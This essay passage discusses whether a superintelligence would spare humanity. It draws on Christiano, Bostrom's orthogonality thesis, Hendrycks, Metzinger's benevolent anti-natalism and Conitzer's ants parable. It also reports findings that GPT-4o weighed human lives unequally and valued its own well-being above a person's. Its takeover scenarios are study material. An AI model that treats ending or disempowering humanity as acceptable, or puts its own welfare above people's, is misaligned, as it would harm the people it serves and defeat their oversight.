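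Even aliens who valued humans might not save them. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that kills everyone but keeps their records, and later sells a copy to a distant civilisation that wants it. The aliens might then run digital humans for their own purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this the most plausible way for humans to go on living after such an AI arrives, but not a happy one.

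The letters have a better argument about the agents that a superintelligence might create. Because nothing travels faster than light, it could not closely supervise a copy of itself around another star, and the copy might develop different goals. If the superintelligence had killed its own makers, it could hardly count on a norm against doing so to restrain the copy. Sparing humans might help establish such a norm. But the superintelligence would probably rather build copies whose goals stayed the same, which would protect it whatever it had done to humans.

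A stranger proposal relies on parallel worlds, which some interpretations of quantum mechanics imply. Suppose humans keep control of AI in one world out of a hundred. They could devote some of their resources to the goals of the superintelligences in the other 99, provided those machines spare their own humans. If sparing humans takes 4.5 × 10^-10 of each machine's resources, the humans in control could make up for all 99 machines' losses with about 4.5 × 10^-8 of theirs, or less than a twenty-millionth. But the worlds cannot communicate, so each side would have to predict what the other would do, and the machines would have to believe that humans in another world would really keep their side of the deal. Chakrabarti's letter acknowledges doubts about whether this could work.

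### A very slight concern for humans

If keeping humans would take so few resources, a superintelligence would not have to care about them very much to do it. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans with less than a trillionth of its resources. He thinks the outcome would depend on whether the AI had any preference about humans, because even a tiny preference would outweigh what it could gain by using their resources. A tiny preference for getting rid of humans would also decide the outcome.

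Humans, the only highly intelligent species we know of, care slightly about weaker creatures, including some that are of no use to them. It seems safe to say that humans would spend more than a millionth of their resources on such creatures' welfare. A superintelligence a thousand times less generous would still spend a billionth of its resources, about twice what it would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight. Language models also learn from a great deal of human writing, and their developers reward them for being considerate, so they may be more likely to acquire some kindness than a species that evolved elsewhere.

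Humans are only one example, and their kindness may have come from an unusual combination of causes, such as living in small groups and having helpless babies. Critics also doubt that a superintelligence that cared slightly about humans would care in the way they need. It might grant all of people's wishes, including foolish ones that ruin them. Or it might like humans in general but prefer improved versions, just as people who are fond of wolves have mostly bred dogs. Christiano himself thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people.

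*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that humans will survive and live well but have only a tiny share of the universe. It compares a superintelligence's attitude towards us to how we would feel if we discovered a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most of us would want to save it from dying out if we could do so safely and with few resources. The paper also argues that being useless could protect humans from mistreatment. Chickens suffer on factory farms because people want their meat and eggs, and a superintelligence would have no similar reason to mistreat humans.

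A commenter calls this a fragile balance. Humans would die out if they were worth slightly less to the superintelligence than other uses of the same resources, and they would get a real share of power if they were worth more. The "future of humanity" in the prediction might also eventually include few or no biological humans. A superintelligence trying to save resources might scan everyone into a computer, or it might let humanity die and restart it later from genetic data, if it considered a gap of ten thousand years acceptable.

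### Intelligence without morality

If wiping out humanity is wrong, it is wrong even for a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, but this might not affect what the machine does. In 2012, Bostrom formulated the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If the thesis is true, a machine could be brilliant at every subject, including ethics, and still have making paperclips as its only goal.

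Häggström defends the orthogonality thesis against the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. They argue that a superintelligence must by definition surpass us at ethical reasoning, so it would realise that killing everyone to make paperclips was wrong, and would change its goal. Häggström replies that it would need a standard to choose between two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. It would therefore choose whichever goal it expected to produce more paperclips, which would nearly always be the one it already had.

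He allows for exceptions. Suppose a stronger AI orders the machine to start protecting ecosystems. If the machine refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If the machine obeys, it will get a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips. The machine would then change its goal for the sake of paperclips, not because it had seen that ecosystems were worth more.

A superintelligence could also understand a moral claim without acting on it, just as an atheist can know the rules of a religious fast without following them. It might agree that killing humans breaks the Ten Commandments or reduces the total amount of pleasure, and still see no reason to care.

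The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not see past its narrow goal of making paperclips to a worthier one. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would have had a different goal from the start, which was to make paperclips until something worthier came along. But he concedes that this reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent machine can have a fixed goal like making paperclips, which is part of what Lindenfors was questioning.

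Häggström thinks moral truth would change a superintelligence's behaviour only if three things were true. There must be objective moral truths (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them (a strong kind of moral cognitivism), and knowing them must compel such an agent to act on them (moral internalism). Philosophers disagree about all three. Häggström doubts that all of them are true but does not rule it out.

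People often do what they believe to be wrong, which is some evidence against the last of the three. A defender could blame this on weakness and selfishness, which a machine might lack. But a machine without selfish desires could have other desires that conflict with morality just as much, such as a desire to make paperclips.

### If there is a moral truth

A superintelligence that acted on moral truth would protect humans only if that truth favoured keeping them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, includes this condition among three that must hold before humans can rely on AI becoming moral by itself: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans when AIs apply them, and AIs choose to follow them. If each premise independently had a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be about 34 per cent. Hendrycks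 considers it folly to bet humanity's future on them.

There are four cases:

| | Moral truth favours keeping humans | Moral truth does not favour keeping humans |
|---|---|---|
| **The superintelligence acts on moral truth** | It keeps them | It may let humanity end or bring this about |
| **It does not** | It keeps them only if its goals give it a reason to | It keeps them only if its goals give it a reason to |

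The top right case should trouble anyone who hopes that a wiser being would save us. Under several of the theories compared earlier, such as the total view, humans would get little or nothing once artificial minds can have better lives. Hendrycks points out that a superintelligence that followed Kant in treating every rational being as an end, never merely as a means, would not kill humans or lie to them. But it would not necessarily help them flourish, so it might do nothing to prevent the gentle fade-out.

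The philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose for society if they did not know what position they would have in it. He thought they would make sure that the worst-off were well off. That could protect humans, but a superintelligence might leave them out of the exercise, just as Hendrycks notes that people seldom imagine they might turn out to be cows. The economist John Harsanyi argued instead that people choosing under these conditions would aim for the highest average well-being, which could favour replacing humans with happier machines.

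Moral truth might also leave open whether humanity should continue. If contractualists are right, the last humans wrong nobody by freely deciding to have no children. A superintelligence that acted on moral truth could then let the species end or keep it going, for example by offering generous help to anyone who wanted a baby. Morality would rule out forcing anybody, but the superintelligence's other goals would determine which option it chose.

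In the bottom row, the outcome depends on what the superintelligence wants. If keeping humans is morally right, a superintelligence that kills them acts wrongly, but that will not help them. If replacing humans is morally right, its indifference to morality could save them. Makers who could give it any goal would then face a difficult choice between what is best for humanity and what is best overall. Bostrom tries to avoid this choice by proposing to reserve one galaxy for humans.

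Häggström also describes a possibility, suggested to him by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, that falls between orthogonality and a single moral truth. A superintelligence's goals might change as it reflects, but settle at one of a few possible end points, depending on where they started. Its makers could not choose just any final goal, but they could try to give it starting goals that lead to a good end point.

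A superintelligence might be as unsure about morality as we are. The letters include a request to keep humans in case it later discovers a universal morality that values them. This uncertainty would be a good moral reason to wait, because it could end humanity later but might not be able to restore it. If it could not tell whether artificial minds were conscious, it would also have a moral reason to keep humans, to ensure that some conscious beings survived. Neither reason would matter to a superintelligence that did not care about morality.

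### A kind machine that wants no more humans

In 2017 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger described a superintelligence that cares about humans and concludes that the kindest thing would be for no more of them to be born. It understands our minds better than we do, and finds that our lives contain more suffering than happiness. It also sees that we can't judge this fairly ourselves, because evolution has given us an "existence bias", a drive to go on living in almost any circumstances. Metzinger called this scenario "benevolent artificial anti-natalism", and offered it as a thought experiment, not a prediction.

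Chakrabarti takes the idea seriously in his letter, admitting that humans may be clinging for too long to what Metzinger calls the "ugly biological bootstrap-phase", and that the letter itself could be a product of the existence bias. He invites the superintelligence to give people the arguments on both sides.

Unlike Benatar's argument, the one Metzinger gives his machine relies on a claim about how much people actually suffer. The claim could be true, and people who want to live could be bad judges of it. But wanting to live can also make life better. Hunger evolved because it makes us eat, but that doesn't mean people are mistaken when they think they enjoy a meal. A superintelligence that could cure depression and chronic pain would also have a less drastic way to reduce suffering than preventing births. To justify preventing them, it would have to show that human lives would still be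 bad after it had done everything it could to improve them.

Even if a superintelligence could show this, it would not be entitled to impose its conclusion on people who wanted children. But a machine that cared only about reducing suffering might not recognise their right to decide. So besides caring about humans, a superintelligence must want them to continue, or at least respect their decision to.

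### Concern that comes from training

A superintelligence might care about humans because its makers trained it to, whether or not there is any moral truth. Häggström's argument about goals would then work in our favour. A machine that wanted humans to flourish would nearly always keep that goal, because humans would rarely flourish more if it stopped caring about them.

But training may give an AI a concern for humans that serves them badly. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants had somehow trained humans to look after them. The ants could specify what they wanted only in terms that ants understand. Conitzer tells the story several times, with a different kind of training each time.

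In the first version, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They are so devoted to these tasks that they study nothing else, and they do not know what to do when a disease kills whole colonies. In the second, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten ants, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms, drop the animals beside the colonies, and try to kill them at the last moment, sometimes too late. The ants would be horrified if they knew, but they have no concept of a farm and never find out.

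Later versions try to prevent this by restricting what humans may do, but each restriction also limits how much they can help. If humans may only give the ants information, they cannot explain infection to them. Humans restricted to actions ants would recognise can lead a sick ant away from the colony but cannot use a fungicide.

Two of the versions directly concern whether a superintelligence would keep us. In one, humans treat the anthill as sacred. They fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect the ants and plan to move Earth to safety as the Sun changes, but they will not alter how the ants live. The ants are about as secure as a species can be, but they might have liked to live on other planets had they known of any. An impartial judge might also wonder whether one species should have so much of the universe at its service.

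In the other, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they could understand physics. Conitzer doubts that this question has an answer, because an ant that understood physics would be a very different creature. The council might give up and maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but then it would be following its own idea of what is good for ants. If a superintelligence did the same for humans, whether any humans were left could depend on the theory of value it happened to choose.

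Comparing humans to ants exaggerates how hard it would be for us to understand a superintelligence, because humans, unlike ants, could ask it to explain its plans and could follow at least some of the answers. Conitzer accepts that many researchers may have a more modest AI in mind, whose plans humans could understand with effort, but he doubts that we can understand everything important. Even with honest explanations, humans might be unable to judge some of the choices that mattered most to them.

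Whether a superintelligence would keep humans also depends on whom it learns to care about. If it had equal concern for every conscious being and could create minds that it thought mattered far more than humans, it might give human interests little weight, much as people who plan a dam seldom consider the squirrels in the valley. Humans would be safer with a superintelligence that was loyal to them in particular, because it would protect their interests even when other minds stood to benefit more. Such loyalty would be as effective a reason to keep humans as an impartial one, although the artificial minds that lost out might call it a prejudice.

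A superintelligence might also feel that it owes something to the people who made it. Chakrabarti's letter calls AIs our "mind children", but concedes that this tie may not create an obligation. Humans often feel grateful to their parents, who usually raised them as well as conceiving them. A machine would feel such gratitude only if its training had produced it.

Even an AI's sincere concern for humans might not last if many AIs were competing. Hendrycks argues that companies and armies will tend to adopt the most effective AIs, and that AIs with fewer scruples will often win because they have more options. An AI that sets aside land for humans has less left for its own expansion than one that doesn't. Hendrycks adds that humans cannot count on kinship to protect them, since they are more closely related to cows than to any AI. A single dominant superintelligence, or a group that could enforce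 agreements among its members, would face less competitive pressure.

### Measuring what models prefer

Researchers have tried to measure how existing AI systems value human lives. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred. They then chose a score for each outcome so that the scores predicted the models' answers as well as possible. The larger models answered more consistently, so a single set of scores described their choices better.

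To compare the value of different people's lives, they varied the number of people in each outcome and fitted a curve to the scores for each group:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of people, a is how strongly the score responds to numbers, and b is the group's starting score. By this measure, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

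These results are alarming if they show what the model would do with real power, but the method may exaggerate the model's preferences. If two groups have the same a but starting scores that differ by 0.23, the formula implies that one life in the favoured group is worth e^(0.23/a) lives in the other. That is about 1.3 lives if a is 1, but about 10 if a is 0.1. So a model that scores an outcome almost the same whether it involves five people or fifty can appear to value one group ten times as much as another, even though it only slightly prefers that group.

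The model also has to pick one of the two outcomes, so a model that valued all lives equally might still lean towards one answer because of the wording. Its answers might also reflect a character it is playing. Language models are trained on many stories about machines that want to survive, and a question about an AI's well-being could prompt them to answer as such a machine would. A model's questionnaire answers may therefore be a poor guide to what it would do if it controlled a power station.

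Even a reliable exchange rate between human lives and the well-being of an AI would not show whether a model preferred that humanity continue, because the model could put a very high value on every living person and have no preference about whether anyone had another child. Researchers could ask it to choose between equally happy human and machine futures, the same choice that would test people's loyalty to humans. They could then repeat the question, making the human future slightly less happy each time, until the model's answer changed. They could also give it a simulated budget and measure how much it set aside for humans.
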